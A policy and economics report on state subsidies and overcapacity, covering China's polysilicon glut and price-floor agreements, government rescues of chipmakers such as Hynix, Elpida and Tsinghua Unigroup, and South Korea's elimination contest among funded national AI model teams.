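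Subsidies for production and innovation led to large and lasting increases in the number of local solar firms and in their output, exports and patenting. Subsidies for installing panels did less for local industry, though they reduced local pollution. These results support the idea that state money can raise the number of competitors, at least within the city that pays.

The economists built a national model to check whether one city's gain was another's loss. The model allows for lost business and for knowledge spreading between firms. In it, the subsidies account for 40 to 50 per cent of the national changes in solar innovation, prices and revenue. The benefits to Chinese citizens exceed the cost of the subsidies by 65 per cent, or by about twice that margin if environmental benefits are included. Innovation subsidies were the most cost-effective.

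These results are a strong argument against calling the whole programme a waste, but the data end before the second glut, so the estimate leaves out the losses of the past three years. A lasting increase in the number of firms is also more useful while demand is growing fast than after capacity exceeds demand.

### The second glut

Solar panels are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Manufacturers slice it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into modules, the finished panels. In August 2026 China could make 3.5 million tonnes of polysilicon a year, enough for 1,400 gigawatts of modules, according to 第一财经's *反内卷政策升级* (2026). The world installed about 698 gigawatts in 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), and forecasts for 2026 were lower, at 600 to 650 gigawatts. Even if China had supplied every panel in the world,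 more than half of its polysilicon capacity would have been surplus.

Some of that capacity exists mainly on paper. Huxiu's *光伏八巨头签署“不低于成本价”倡议* (2026) estimates usable capacity at 2.3 to 2.5 million tonnes a year. That is still about twice the 1.16 to 1.27 million tonnes that Chinese wafer makers were likely to use in 2026.

Prices fell well below cost. 第一财经 reports that at the end of July 2026, margins after all costs were about minus 50 per cent for polysilicon, minus 73 per cent for wafers and minus 16 per cent for cells, while module makers roughly broke even. In the first half of the year, polysilicon output fell by about 10 per cent from a year earlier and module output by 35 per cent. Most producers had therefore cut output, but not by enough to bring supply into line with demand.

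### Why producers kept going

A plant can have good reasons to sell at a loss. In June 2026, polysilicon cost an average of 39,000 to 40,000 yuan a tonne to make, according to 金融界's *多晶硅期货午后涨停* (2026). The cash cost, which leaves out items such as depreciation, was 35,000 to 36,000 yuan. At a price of 37,000 yuan, a plant with a full cost of 39,500 and a cash cost of 35,500 would lose 2,500 yuan on each tonne. If it stopped production, it would still bear the 4,000 yuan a tonne in non-cash costs, so it would lose less by continuing.

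At late July's price of about 31,000 a tonne, the same plant would lose 8,500 a tonne if it ran and 4,000 if it stopped. Sunk costs alone can't explain why an average plant would produce at that price. Yet 第一财经 quotes one forecast that China's polysilicon output would rise to 110,000 tonnes in August.

Part of the explanation is that costs vary widely between plants. Electricity accounts for more than 60 per cent of production costs, according to Futures Daily's *从“抱团减产”到“自主博弈”* (2026), a report from the producing region of Xinjiang. Firms there with their own wind and solar farms paid less than 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while coal power cost more than 0.5. A tonne of polysilicon takes roughly 50,000 kilowatt-hours, so the cheaper power saves about 15,000 yuan a tonne. These firms could cover their running costs even in July. Some ran at or above full capacity, and one was expanding.

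Higher-cost firms had other reasons to stay in the market. Huxiu says stopping and restarting a polysilicon plant is expensive, and closing it permanently forces the owner to write off its value while still owing money on it. A bank that extends the loan to avoid recording a loss softens the firm's budget constraint.

Firms were also waiting for one another to quit. Suppose a company loses 30 million yuan a year but expects to earn 20 million a year for five years once a rival closes. It can rationally wait three years for the rival to close. If the rival makes the same calculation, both may lose more than the survivor would later earn. Producers in Xinjiang told Futures Daily that whoever cut output first would lose market share, and that the low-cost leaders were hoping smaller firms would leave.

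Private ownership probably hardened some firms' budgets. S&P's Chinese ratings arm, in *光伏“反内卷”下的深度调整* (2025), notes that most solar manufacturers, unlike steel and coal producers, are private, so it is harder for the government to order cuts. A metals company in Xinjiang closed all its polysilicon lines at the end of 2025 and did not reopen them when cheaper power became available. Futures Daily found that younger managers taking over family firms were less willing than the founders to keep funding losses. There is much less evidence that cities rescued producers in this second glut than that they rescued Suntech, so soft budgets are probably not the main reason the glut has lasted.

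### The incentive to break an agreement

If every producer cuts output, the price rises and they all gain. But each gains even more if the others cut and it does not. Suppose eight firms have running costs of 10 a unit, and the price is 100 minus the number of units they make in total. If each makes 10 units, the price is 20 and each earns 100. If each makes only 7, the price rises to 44 and each earns 238. A firm that goes back to 10 while the others stay at 7 lowers the price to 41 but earns 310.

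Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 72 to that firm, and a fine of 80 would prevent this if the firm were sure to have to pay it. A local sponsor makes the agreement harder to enforce. If the firm's home city values each unit at 5 for the taxes and jobs it brings, the three extra units are worth another 15 to the city. The firm and the city together gain 87, so the city could help pay the fine and both would still be better off. An agreement among sponsored firms can hold, but it needs heavier penalties.

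### The joint cuts of 2025

Wang reports that the campaign against involution came from the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, and that President Xi Jinping called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. From late 2024 the China Photovoltaic Industry Association organized agreements among solar firms, set indicative minimum prices and explored production quotas, according to OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to Coordinated Controls*.

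The law was of limited help. A market participant told OPIS that the existing Pricing Law already bans sales below cost, so the new draft ban may add little. Huxiu explains that courts compare a company's prices with its own costs, so an efficient producer can legally sell at a price that ruins its competitors.

In December 2025 the leading polysilicon makers set up a joint company to buy surplus plants and close them permanently. It planned to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) and idle roughly a third of the country's production, according to pv magazine (2026). The six largest producers had nearly 2.5 million tonnes of capacity and the rest had 700,000. A third of the total is about 1.07 million tonnes, so even if the company had bought out every smaller rival, the six would have had to close about 370,000 tonnes of their own. Agreeing on which of their own plants to close would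 have been harder than agreeing to buy out smaller rivals.

Meanwhile the producers were cutting output together. Prices rose from near 30,000 yuan a tonne in 2025 to about 60,000 in early January 2026, the highest in 20 months, according to Trivium China's *Regulators strike down solar industry consolidation efforts* (2026). Both the cuts and expectations of government action pushed prices up.

By then the competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), had received a growing number of complaints that producers were using "industry self-discipline" as a cover for raising prices. In early January it called in the association and the six producers and told them not to agree on capacity, output or prices, not to divide the market according to what each paid into the joint company, and not to exchange information on costs. It gave them until 20 January to submit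 plans for correcting their behaviour. Polysilicon futures, which are contracts for later delivery, fell about 12 per cent in two days.

Trivium China called the decision an enormous setback, because higher prices were needed to bring the industry back into balance. Finet saw it as a correction in favour of module makers, which had been paying more for polysilicon while barely making money. Both could be right. A price of 60,000 was about 50 per cent above the average full cost, and the companies paying it were other struggling solar manufacturers.

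This episode is some evidence that firms with local backing can slow down together. The regulator, not a defecting member, ended the formal arrangement. But it might not have lasted anyway. At 60,000 yuan a tonne, an average idle plant could have earned about 20,000 yuan a tonne by restarting. By June, when the price was back to around 40,000, Futures Daily found that producers were deciding their own output and no longer saw reason to act together. They talked about costs, cash and market share, not pressure from local governments.

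### A price floor with the state behind it

The central government kept trying to reduce the surplus, but it moved towards rules that apply to all producers. In July 2026 three ministries and agencies issued compulsory limits on energy use, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). These limits target inefficient plants without requiring rivals to agree on who should close.

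Analysts disagree about how much the limits will reduce capacity. 第一财经 cites one broker's estimate that only about 45 per cent of existing polysilicon capacity meets the new standard. Another firm expects upgrades to save many of the plants that fall short, so that about 20 per cent of capacity closes, most of it long idle. If the second estimate is right, the standard will mainly close plants that were not adding to supply.

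On 27 July the industry association published a common method for calculating costs. Four days later SAMR told 27 solar companies to stop predatory pricing or risk enforcement action, according to TaiyangNews' *Chinese Regulator Issues Guidance Against 'Predatory' PV Pricing*. On 6 August eight polysilicon makers that together hold more than 90 per cent of usable capacity pledged not to sell below full cost and to report any among them that did to the regulator.

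Huxiu warned that the pledge could count as evidence of price-fixing. It also pointed out that the eight companies had different interests. Tongwei and GCL use much of their own polysilicon, while Daqo and Xinte depend on selling it and so suffer more when customers refuse a higher price. Customers did refuse at first, and Willis (2026), in *China's polysilicon market halts as industry enters wait-and-see phase for price rebalancing*, reported a week with no new deals.

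The eight met again in Hangzhou on 11 October and set a minimum price of 43,000 yuan a tonne, according to Shanghai Securities News' *硅料龙头会议明确价格底线* (2026). Of the two companies contacted for National Business Daily's *硅料头部企业杭州开会划定价格底线？* (2026), one confirmed the report, while the other said the meeting had taken place but nobody had discussed prices. If the report is accurate, the producers agreed on the kind of price floor that SAMR had forbidden in January, though this one was close to cost and fitted the government's campaign against dumping.

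| Date | Polysilicon price, yuan a tonne | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, before the joint cuts took effect | About 30,000 | Futures Daily |
| Early January 2026 | About 60,000 | Trivium China |
| June 2026 | About 40,000 | Futures Daily |
| Late July 2026 | 30,000 to 32,000 | Caixin Global |
| Late September 2026 | 43,000 | Shanghai Securities News |

Polysilicon output eventually fell, by 27 per cent between September and November. Chinese plants made about 120,400 tonnes in September, 109,500 in October and 88,100 in November, and the silicon industry's association expected about 85,000 in December, according to 东方财富网's *硅业分会：综合预计12月国内多晶硅产量将减至8.5万吨左右 环比降幅约3.5%* (2026). The pledge may have caused this fairly directly, because a producer that won't sell below 43,000 yuan and can't find buyers at that price has to store what it makes or make less.

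The price is weakly supported. It was still 43,000 in early November, but only two or three producers were signing new orders, according to the association's *本周多晶硅供给收缩延续 供需关系改善* (2026). Stocks had grown to 587,000 tonnes by the end of October, enough for about six and a half months of demand. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon News* notes that futures have traded well below the price for immediate delivery since the regulator threatened action against dumping. Traders seem to doubt that the price floor will hold.

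The autumn cuts suggest that a few large producers can cut production together when the national government supports the effort and threatens to punish cheating. But the producers had also lost a lot of money by then, so it is hard to tell how much the threat mattered. Polysilicon also suits such an agreement unusually well, because eight firms control nearly all the usable capacity and outsiders can track output, prices and electricity use.

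### Fewer owners, but how much less capacity?

Mergers are another way to hold output down. In September SAMR let Tongwei, the largest producer, buy Lihao, another of the eight, without conditions, according to 金融界's *市场监管总局无条件批准通威收购丽豪清能股权案* (2026). Together they have about 1.1 million tonnes of capacity. The regulator reasoned that the market had many competitors and plenty of capacity, so the surplus helped to justify the merger.

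A merged company has less reason to break an agreement, because it bears more of the damage from a lower price. In the example above, a single firm gained 72 by running at full output. If two of the eight firms merge and both plants go back to 10 units, the price drops to 38 and the merged company gains 84, or only 42 per plant. But buying a rival doesn't close its factories, and Lihao was building another 100,000 tonnes of capacity.

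Producers have permanently closed little capacity compared with the surplus. Some have left and others have stopped production for long periods, and ten were still operating in early December 2026. The 50 billion yuan plan does not appear to have closed any plants. An unconfirmed estimate after the Hangzhou meeting was that capacity would shrink from 3.5 million to 2.4 million tonnes. Even at the lower figure, China could make about twice as much polysilicon as its wafer makers were expected to use in 2026.

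## Semiconductors: state money where the leading edge stays narrow

Chipmaking resembles frontier AI more than cars or solar panels do, because each generation of advanced chips needs a more expensive factory than the last. A chipmaker that skips a generation can keep selling older chips, but it loses the customers who need the best ones and may never win them back. Governments have spent heavily to keep chipmakers competing at the leading edge, and some of the rescues are now old enough to judge.

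### Why so few firms make the most advanced chips

Chipmakers name each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* explains that these numbers no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of the chip.

*The Semiconductor Industry and South Korea's Hynix Corporation* (Manyin, Cooney and Grimmett, 2003) put the cost of a new, up-to-date plant at $3 billion. According to *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* (Tom's Hardware), a leading-edge plant now costs $20 billion to $30 billion, and a single machine for printing circuits can cost $200 million. In the first section's example, a tenfold rise in the fixed cost would cut a market of twelve firms to three or four if sales stayed the same. Chip sales have grown enormously, but the number of leading manufacturers has still fallen.

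The number of producers fell early in DRAM, the chips used as a computer's working memory. About a dozen American companies made DRAM in the mid-1980s. By 2003 only Micron was left, and four companies had more than 80 per cent of world sales. In logic chips, which do the calculating, McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* counts only a few companies that can both design and make chips at 14 nanometres or below. At 5 and 3 nanometres the contenders are TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. But SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* found that TSMC made every noteworthy leading-edge design of those generations, including Intel's.

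Timing makes the cost harder to bear. A chipmaker can't close its factory during a slump and sell from inventory, because the inventory soon becomes obsolete. It also has to pay for the next generation while losing money, or it will have nothing competitive to sell when demand returns. According to the OECD, a plant producing at 5 nanometres and below also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

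Many chipmakers have stayed in business after leaving the leading edge. The cost of making a transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built, stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, so customers who don't need the extra speed have little reason to pay for newer chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Legacy Process Nodes Going Strong* quotes an industry executive saying that many manufacturers still produce at 130 nanometres and above. These manufacturers resemble the AI companies that stop training base models and sell services built on someone else's.

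### What the Big Fund bought

China's main answer has been the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It started in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan, mostly from the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. A second phase followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan and a third in 2024 with 344 billion, for a total of about 687 billion. The third phase's $47.5 billion would pay for roughly two leading-edge plants.

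According to TrendForce, about 67 per cent of the first phase's investment went to chip manufacturing and only 6 per cent to equipment and materials. Much of the money supported a few chosen companies. Wang names SMIC, which makes logic chips to other companies' designs, and YMTC, which makes flash memory, the kind that keeps data when the power is off. She also names the equipment makers NAURA and Piotech.

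Some critics doubt that the fund was so selective. eeNews Europe's *China doubles down on Big Fund* recalls criticism that the first phase was a "scattergun" exposed to waste and fraud. TechInsights' *China's Semiconductor industry in failure phase* describes Chinese policy in general as giving a market more money than it can absorb, then letting unprofitable companies fail. That description fits the local projects better than it does the Big Fund. A fund can hold many small stakes and still have most of its money in a few companies, because a single chip factory costs as much as hundreds of start-ups.

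YMTC's registered capital of 38.6 billion yuan came from the Big Fund, the state-linked conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, and investment companies backed by Hubei province. Caixin's *Rescuing China's Would-Be Chipmaking Champion* (2021) quotes an analyst who thought YMTC would need more than 500 billion yuan over the following ten years, which is more than the first two phases of the Big Fund combined. A government can afford to spend that much on one or two companies but not on fifty.

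Concentration has not yet brought SMIC to the leading edge. In early 2021 its most advanced product was a 14-nanometre chip, although it owned about ten machines that could in principle make 7-nanometre ones. As of late 2026, export controls still prevent it from buying extreme ultraviolet machines, and more state money would not change that. Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III* reports that the fund's third phase gives priority to making the equipment in China, presumably for this reason.

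Export controls also help SMIC in one respect, because Chinese designers who cannot order advanced chips abroad have to buy from domestic manufacturers. Two separate markets can support more firms than one, as in the first section's arithmetic, though the extra firm may be a generation or more behind.

CXMT, which makes DRAM, seems to be in a more comfortable position. The price rises that Yap reported suggest it has more orders than it can fill. It doesn't currently seem likely to need a rescue, but memory prices swing so violently that one good year is weak evidence of how it will fare in the next slump.

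### The Wuhan plant that never made a chip

Local governments wanted chip factories too. In November 2017 Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, helped found Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), which planned to spend 128 billion yuan and make chips at 14 and 7 nanometres. Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist*, a translation of an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, attributes the district's eagerness partly to envy of another Wuhan district, where YMTC was already succeeding.

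The private founders promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90 per cent of the company and never paid it. Gan reports in *Out of bargaining chips* that the district paid 200 million for the other 10 per cent, then put in another 8 billion in early 2019. None of the founders had a background in chips, and one used a false name and false job titles. When an employee asked this founder why they were not starting with something simpler, he answered, "if we do 14nm chips, we'll be worth 120 billion."

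HSMC used the district's money to hire Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, whose reputation helped it buy an advanced lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. The machine arrived in December 2019, and a month later HSMC mortgaged it, unused, for 580 million yuan. By then, construction workers were at the district's offices demanding 50 million yuan in unpaid wages.

City records show that HSMC received 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019. 36Kr's reporters estimated that 12.4 billion should have remained after known expenses, but by July 2020 the accounts held a little over 10 million. The district took full control that November, hoping to finish the main buildings and find new investors. In February 2021 the district gave up and HSMC told its staff to resign, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). The plant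 had not produced any chips, and when Zhang visited the following month, she found bare brick and exposed steel (*China's semiconductors*).

Dongxihu district paid a second time for HSMC, a failing chipmaker, and the second payment was forty times the first. It stopped because the project still needed 112.3 billion yuan, about fourteen times what the district had already put in. HSMC did not qualify for national funding either, because it had not completed the land and environmental procedures for its second stage. A district that wants to rescue a chipmaker can therefore still impose a hard budget constraint if it runs out of money.

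HSMC was a fraud, so it is weak evidence about honest projects that overrun. But it shows why Dewatripont and Maskin's argument requires founders to have something to lose. HSMC's founders had invested nothing, and Gan reports that one of them was said to be running about a dozen other chip projects afterwards.

Some better-known projects also failed. TrendForce lists Quanxin, another government-backed company that planned to make 14-nanometre chips, and a plant in Chengdu for which the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries had pledged $10 billion. GlobalFoundries abandoned the plant in 2018, after the shell was built. In October 2020 the national planning agency warned that officials who backed chip projects would be held responsible for large losses. None of these projects had reached the leading edge, so their collapse did not reduce the number of firms there.

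### Tsinghua Unigroup and its lenders

Tsinghua Unigroup was a much larger and more serious company than HSMC. Tsinghua University in Beijing owned 51 per cent, and a company controlled by the chairman, Zhao Weiguo, owned the rest. From 2013 Unigroup entered the industry through acquisitions. It paid 16.2 billion yuan for two phone-chip designers, which it merged as Unisoc, and $2.5 billion for a majority of the networking company H3C. It also held 51 per cent of YMTC. Unigroup's total assets almost tripled between 2015 and 2019, to 297.8 billion yuan.

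Unigroup paid for much of this with short-term debt, although a memory factory takes many years to earn back its cost. Lenders accepted this mismatch as long as they believed the university would support the company. In 2018 the university announced a plan to sell its stake, as part of a national reform of university businesses, and from March 2019 Unigroup could no longer sell bonds. This is unusually direct evidence of a soft budget constraint, though Unigroup's growing debts and American hostility to its acquisitions must also have worried lenders.

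Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted in November 2020, and a court opened bankruptcy proceedings in July 2021. *Tsinghua Unigroup Defends Restructuring Plan* (Liao, 2021) reports that the company's assets were valued at 121.5 billion yuan and that it owed 137.6 billion. A consortium led by two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road, won the bidding and paid 60 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Bankrupt Unigroup Gets $9.4 Billion to Advance Restructuring* (2022).

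How much of that was public money is unclear. Yole Group's *Tsinghua Unigroup restructuring receives go ahead from court* calls the two firms state-owned funds, while China Economic Review's *Unigroup takes next step in restructuring* calls them private equity. But *Chinese Chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup Completes Bankruptcy Reorganization* (Ding, 2022) notes that the consortium had to beat Alibaba, a rich private company, so the purchase was not simply a favour to a firm with no other bidders.

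The shareholders lost everything, including the university's majority stake, but most lenders did well. Under the plan Pan describes in *Tsinghua Unigroup's creditors, shareholders back troubled tech conglomerate's debt restructuring plan*, creditors with large unsecured claims would recover at least 95 per cent. In mid-2026 they still had up to four years to wait for some of that money, so their real loss was larger unless they earned interest in the meantime.

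Foreign bondholders also waited for repayment. Holders of $2 billion of bonds that Unigroup had guaranteed received 94 per cent of their principal in cash in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case. Holders of another $449.2 million had only a keepwell deed, a parent company's promise to keep a subsidiary solvent, without guaranteeing its debt. They received 66 per cent, plus 2 per cent if they consented to the deal, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Joint Liquidators on Tsinghua Unigroup's Successful Restructuring and Settlement* (2026).

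The main chip businesses survived Unigroup's bankruptcy, and the number of chipmakers didn't change. Most of the businesses passed to the consortium, while local media reported that a Hubei state investment group would take over YMTC. The budget constraint was hard for Unigroup's shareholders but fairly soft for its lenders. They recovered 95 per cent despite the company's reckless expansion, so they have little reason to refuse a similar borrower.

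In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and related crimes. *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025) lists losses that add up to about 1.4 billion yuan, or 1 per cent of Unigroup's debts, so corruption does not explain the bankruptcy. In *Former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup sentenced to death for corruption*, Clarke places his case among those of several executives from Unigroup, venture firms and the Big Fund. Officials who watched those cases may be slower to fund a second round, even if it has merit.

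### How Korean banks saved Hynix

In 1999 the South Korean government pressed Hyundai's electronics company to take over its weaker rival LG Semiconductor, so that the country would have two DRAM makers instead of three. The merged company, later called Hynix, started with far too much debt. In *Hynix Semiconductor* (2008), a Columbia Business School panel discussion, Robert Fallon, who later ran the company's main bank, said that Hyundai had paid 6.1 trillion won for a business worth 1.3 trillion.

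The price of a DRAM chip fell from $12 or $13 to about $1 as demand for computers collapsed. Manyin and his co-authors describe a waiting game much like the one in polysilicon. Hynix survived on four aid packages.

| Date | What creditors did for Hynix |
|---|---|
| January 2001 | The state-owned Korea Development Bank refinanced 1.3 trillion won of bonds, with government guarantees |
| May 2001 | Seventeen banks bought 1 trillion won of its bonds |
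| October 2001 | Creditors agreed to swap 3 trillion won of debt for shares, postpone 4.4 trillion and lend 650 billion more |
| December 2002 | Creditors swapped another 1.9 trillion won for shares and postponed 3 trillion until 2006 |

The South Korean government had taken over several of Hynix's creditor banks after the financial crisis of 1997. Banks in which it was the largest shareholder supplied more than 90 per cent of the new loans to Hynix in October 2001. Critics saw the loans as a disguised government bailout of a company that, with its suppliers, supported more than 150,000 jobs. But Seoul Bank, which the government also owned, refused to lend more and accepted a loss of about 75 per cent on its existing loans.

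The banks also had a strong financial motive to avoid liquidating Hynix. Leahy's *How Hynix emerged from the perfect storm* quotes O.C. Kwon, the Hynix executive in charge of the restructuring, who told them they would recover less than 20 per cent if they liquidated. The four largest creditors had each lent more than $1 billion and were too weak to absorb such a loss, which put them in much the same position as the lone backer in the first section.

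Hynix had more than 100 creditors, however, and dispersed lending is supposed to make refinancing harder. A Korean law of 2001 removed much of that difficulty by letting creditors with 75 per cent of the votes decide for all of them. Governments can soften budget constraints without spending anything, by making it easier for lenders to agree.

Kwon also claimed that the banks never gave Hynix a cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 650 billion won of new loans in October 2001. Most of the help was certainly debt relief. Even at the bottom of the market, he said, Hynix's sales covered its running costs but not its interest.

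In April 2002 Micron agreed to buy Hynix's memory business for shares worth several billion dollars. The government and the main creditors supported the sale, which would have ended Hynix's independence. Earlier support had kept Hynix in business long enough for its board to reject the deal, and the furious creditors then replaced the management.

The creditors were eventually glad of the refusal. They had acquired their shares at an average of about 12,000 won each and began selling them at 19,300 won in October 2005. Hynix made a record profit of more than $2 billion in 2006. But nobody could count on this in 2001, when consultants were recommending a sale.

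### Duties, and a factory in Wuxi

The United States, the European Union and Japan treated the rescue as an unfair subsidy and imposed countervailing duties, which are import taxes meant to cancel out a foreign subsidy. The American rate was 44 per cent, according to IndustryWeek. South Korea challenged the duties at the World Trade Organization. It won the first round against the United States but lost on appeal in 2005. The appeal judges found that the first panel had wrongly second-guessed the American investigators, according to the USTR, the American trade office.

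*Japan Countervailing Duties on Dynamic Random Access Memories from Korea* explains that a panel in the dispute with Japan accepted the October 2001 package as a subsidy but not the December 2002 package. By the time of the second package, the creditors owned much of the company, and an owner protecting its investment may be acting commercially. Even trade lawyers with access to the banks' records find it hard to tell a rescue from a sensible second investment.

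Duties can make a rescue less attractive by shrinking the rescued company's market. Hynix avoided them by building a $2 billion plant in Wuxi, China, with the European chipmaker ST Microelectronics and shipping to Western customers from there. Hynix contributed $250 million in cash and used equipment worth about the same. Fallon called the city's financing absolutely essential, so duties imposed in response to one government's support pushed Hynix to rely on another government.

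### Why Elpida's rescue did not last

Japan tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its DRAM makers had once led the world, and in 1999 the trade ministry strongly backed a merger of NEC's and Hitachi's DRAM businesses, which became Elpida. By 2003 Elpida had absorbed Mitsubishi Electric's DRAM business. After prices crashed again, the state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought 30 billion yen of Elpida's shares in 2009 and joined three private banks in lending it another 110 billion yen, according to AFP (2012). *Collapse of Elpida Tarnishes Hopes for Industrial Policy Revival* adds that the government had promised to cover 80 per cent of losses on such investments.

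Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012. It blamed falling prices, the strong yen and floods in Thailand that had disrupted production of hard drives and therefore computers. Venkatesh and Abbott, in *Micron acquires bankrupt Elpida to consolidate DRAM market*, put Elpida's debt at $5.6 billion. Micron bought the company for $2.5 billion, most of which was to go to creditors over seven years without interest.

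Elpida's lenders had less to lose than Hynix's. The Shashi's *Taking ¥30bn of state preferred shares under the Industrial Revitalisation Act (2009)* argues that the state's money postponed the crisis without tying any bank to Elpida's survival, and may have discouraged a private bank from taking the lead. A modest rescue can thus combine the drawbacks of saving a company and letting it fail, since it keeps the company in the market through another round of losses but leaves nobody with a strong reason to pay for the next.

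Elpida's president, Yukio Sakamoto, thought one more year would have been enough for the company to survive. The business earned 39 billion yen in the second quarter of 2013, as it passed to Micron, according to The Shashi's *Filing for corporate reorganisation and the sale to Micron Technology (2012)*. But part of that profit may have come from Elpida's exit. With one fewer independent producer, prices were less likely to fall, so Elpida might have earned less had it stayed independent.

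### What the extra competitor was worth

The rescue of Hynix kept a competitor alive for good. SK Group later bought the company, and in 2022 it was the world's second-largest DRAM maker, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hynix Once Under Scrutiny, Now SK's 'Top Contributor'*. But the number of producers kept shrinking. The same Shashi account of the 2009 rescue argues that by then every DRAM maker except Samsung depended on its government or its banks, so more aid would only have prolonged the contest. If four governments each pay to keep one company in a market with room for three, one government will eventually lose its money, so Hynix's survival may have made Elpida's less likely.

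Customers probably gained from lower prices, though the rescue cannot have caused the crash of 2001, because Hynix had only about a fifth of the market and demand had collapsed for everybody. Its bankruptcy would not necessarily have removed much supply either, since a buyer could have kept running the plants that covered their operating costs. The more lasting benefit was one more independent seller, as a sale to Micron would have reduced the leading producers from four to three. When DRAM prices recovered to $3 or $4 in early 2002 despite weak computer sales, American antitrust investigators began to examine all four for collusion.

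Rivals bore some of the cost of the rescue. Micron lost about $1 billion in each of its 2001 and 2002 financial years and laid off a tenth of its staff in 2003, and losses like these leave a company less to spend on its next generation of chips. Hynix was also short of research money during the rescue. Its chief executive at the time, Eui-Jei Woo, described a vicious circle in which too little research led to weaker products, lower sales and still less research. Hynix later moved quickly into flash memory with ST Microelectronics, which gave customers another supplier there too. It is hard to say whether the rescue made memory technology as a whole advance faster or slower, because the slump that made it necessary also cut every producer's budget.

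## South Korea's elimination contest and other national champions

Hynix's creditors had to decide whether to keep funding the company after it had run out of money. When South Korea began to fund AI models in 2025, its science ministry announced a schedule for withdrawing support. It would back five teams, drop one every six months and have two left in 2027.

### What the five teams received

Fifteen consortia applied, according to Asia Business Daily's *15 Teams Including Naver, LG, and Kakao Join the Independent AI Model*. In August 2025 the ministry picked five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud (part of the country's main search company), NC AI (part of a games company) and Upstage, a start-up. Each had to build a model from scratch that reached at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's latest models. Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development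 and Open Source Policies* describes the support.

| Support in 2025 | Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research | 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 older H100s |
| Shared data | All five teams | 10 billion won of jointly bought data and 20 billion won of broadcast video |
| Each team's own datasets | All five teams | 2.8 billion won each |
| Staff costs | Upstage, the only team to ask | Pay and research costs of a team recruited abroad |

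SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no chips at first because the ministry had hired them to lease chips to the project.

The Korea Times (2025) put the cost for all five teams at around 200 billion won ($136 million). By August 2026 the ministry had raised the allocation to about 1,000 B200s for each remaining team. An official valued this at 40 billion won per team for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). That is about $30 million, a fiftieth of the $1.5 billion that *Memory Scarcity* gives for one frontier training run in 2026.

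### Two reviews and an extra place

In each review, benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) counted for 40 points, outside experts' judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25. In January 2026 LG AI Research came first and NC AI last, so the ministry eliminated NC AI as planned. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but according to DigitalToday the ministry removed it too because its model was not independent enough.

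The ministry required each team to train all of its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) itself. Naver Cloud had taken the parts that process video and sound from another developer's open model and left their weights unchanged. After the review was over, it replied that it had its own versions and that the borrowed parts played a small role. In the briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung promised more specific standards for the next review, so the original rule had probably not been clear enough.

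The ministry had lost two teams instead of one, so it opened an extra place. Naver Cloud and NC AI could apply again, and Ryu said their January results would not affect their applications. Neither was interested, nor was Kakao, which had applied unsuccessfully in 2025, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Many in the industry thought a second failure would hurt a company more than the support would help it. Only two start-ups applied, DigitalToday reported. The ministry chose Motif Technologies, which had also lost in 2025, and gave it 768 B200 chips.

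Motif was eliminated in August 2026 after six months in the contest. It had the best benchmark result of the four remaining teams but the lowest total score. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The ministry said Motif had lost narrowly, on usability. Motif lodged an objection, but *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that it wanted the detailed scores and criteria rather than reinstatement.

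Motif also complained about the scoring formula, and the arithmetic supports its complaint. The index was worth 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and Motif's 16-point lead over LG AI Research shrank to about 4 points. The ministry seems to have divided each index score by four, which narrowed the gaps between teams because no model came close to 100. If the best model had received all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif's lead would have been 8.5 points. The margin was so narrow that a different formula could have eliminated a different team, although the ministry says the companies had agreed to the criteria.

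### Why a fixed date might prevent a second payment

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a lone backer pays a second 10 to get 12 back because it has no better use for the money. In an elimination contest, the backer can spend that money on a surviving team instead. If the same 10 would add 14 to what that team can achieve, the backer does better to stop funding the weaker team, whose founder can foresee this. Short rounds also make it easier to stop, since six months of chip rental is a small sum to write off.

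This works only while chips are scarce. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that the ministry had designed the project when it had too few chips for everyone, according to *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (서, 2026). With more chips available, he wanted to ask how to develop more contenders rather than whom to eliminate. But if there are enough chips for everyone, dropping a weak team no longer helps the strong ones, and the ministry is again like the backer with no better use for its 10.

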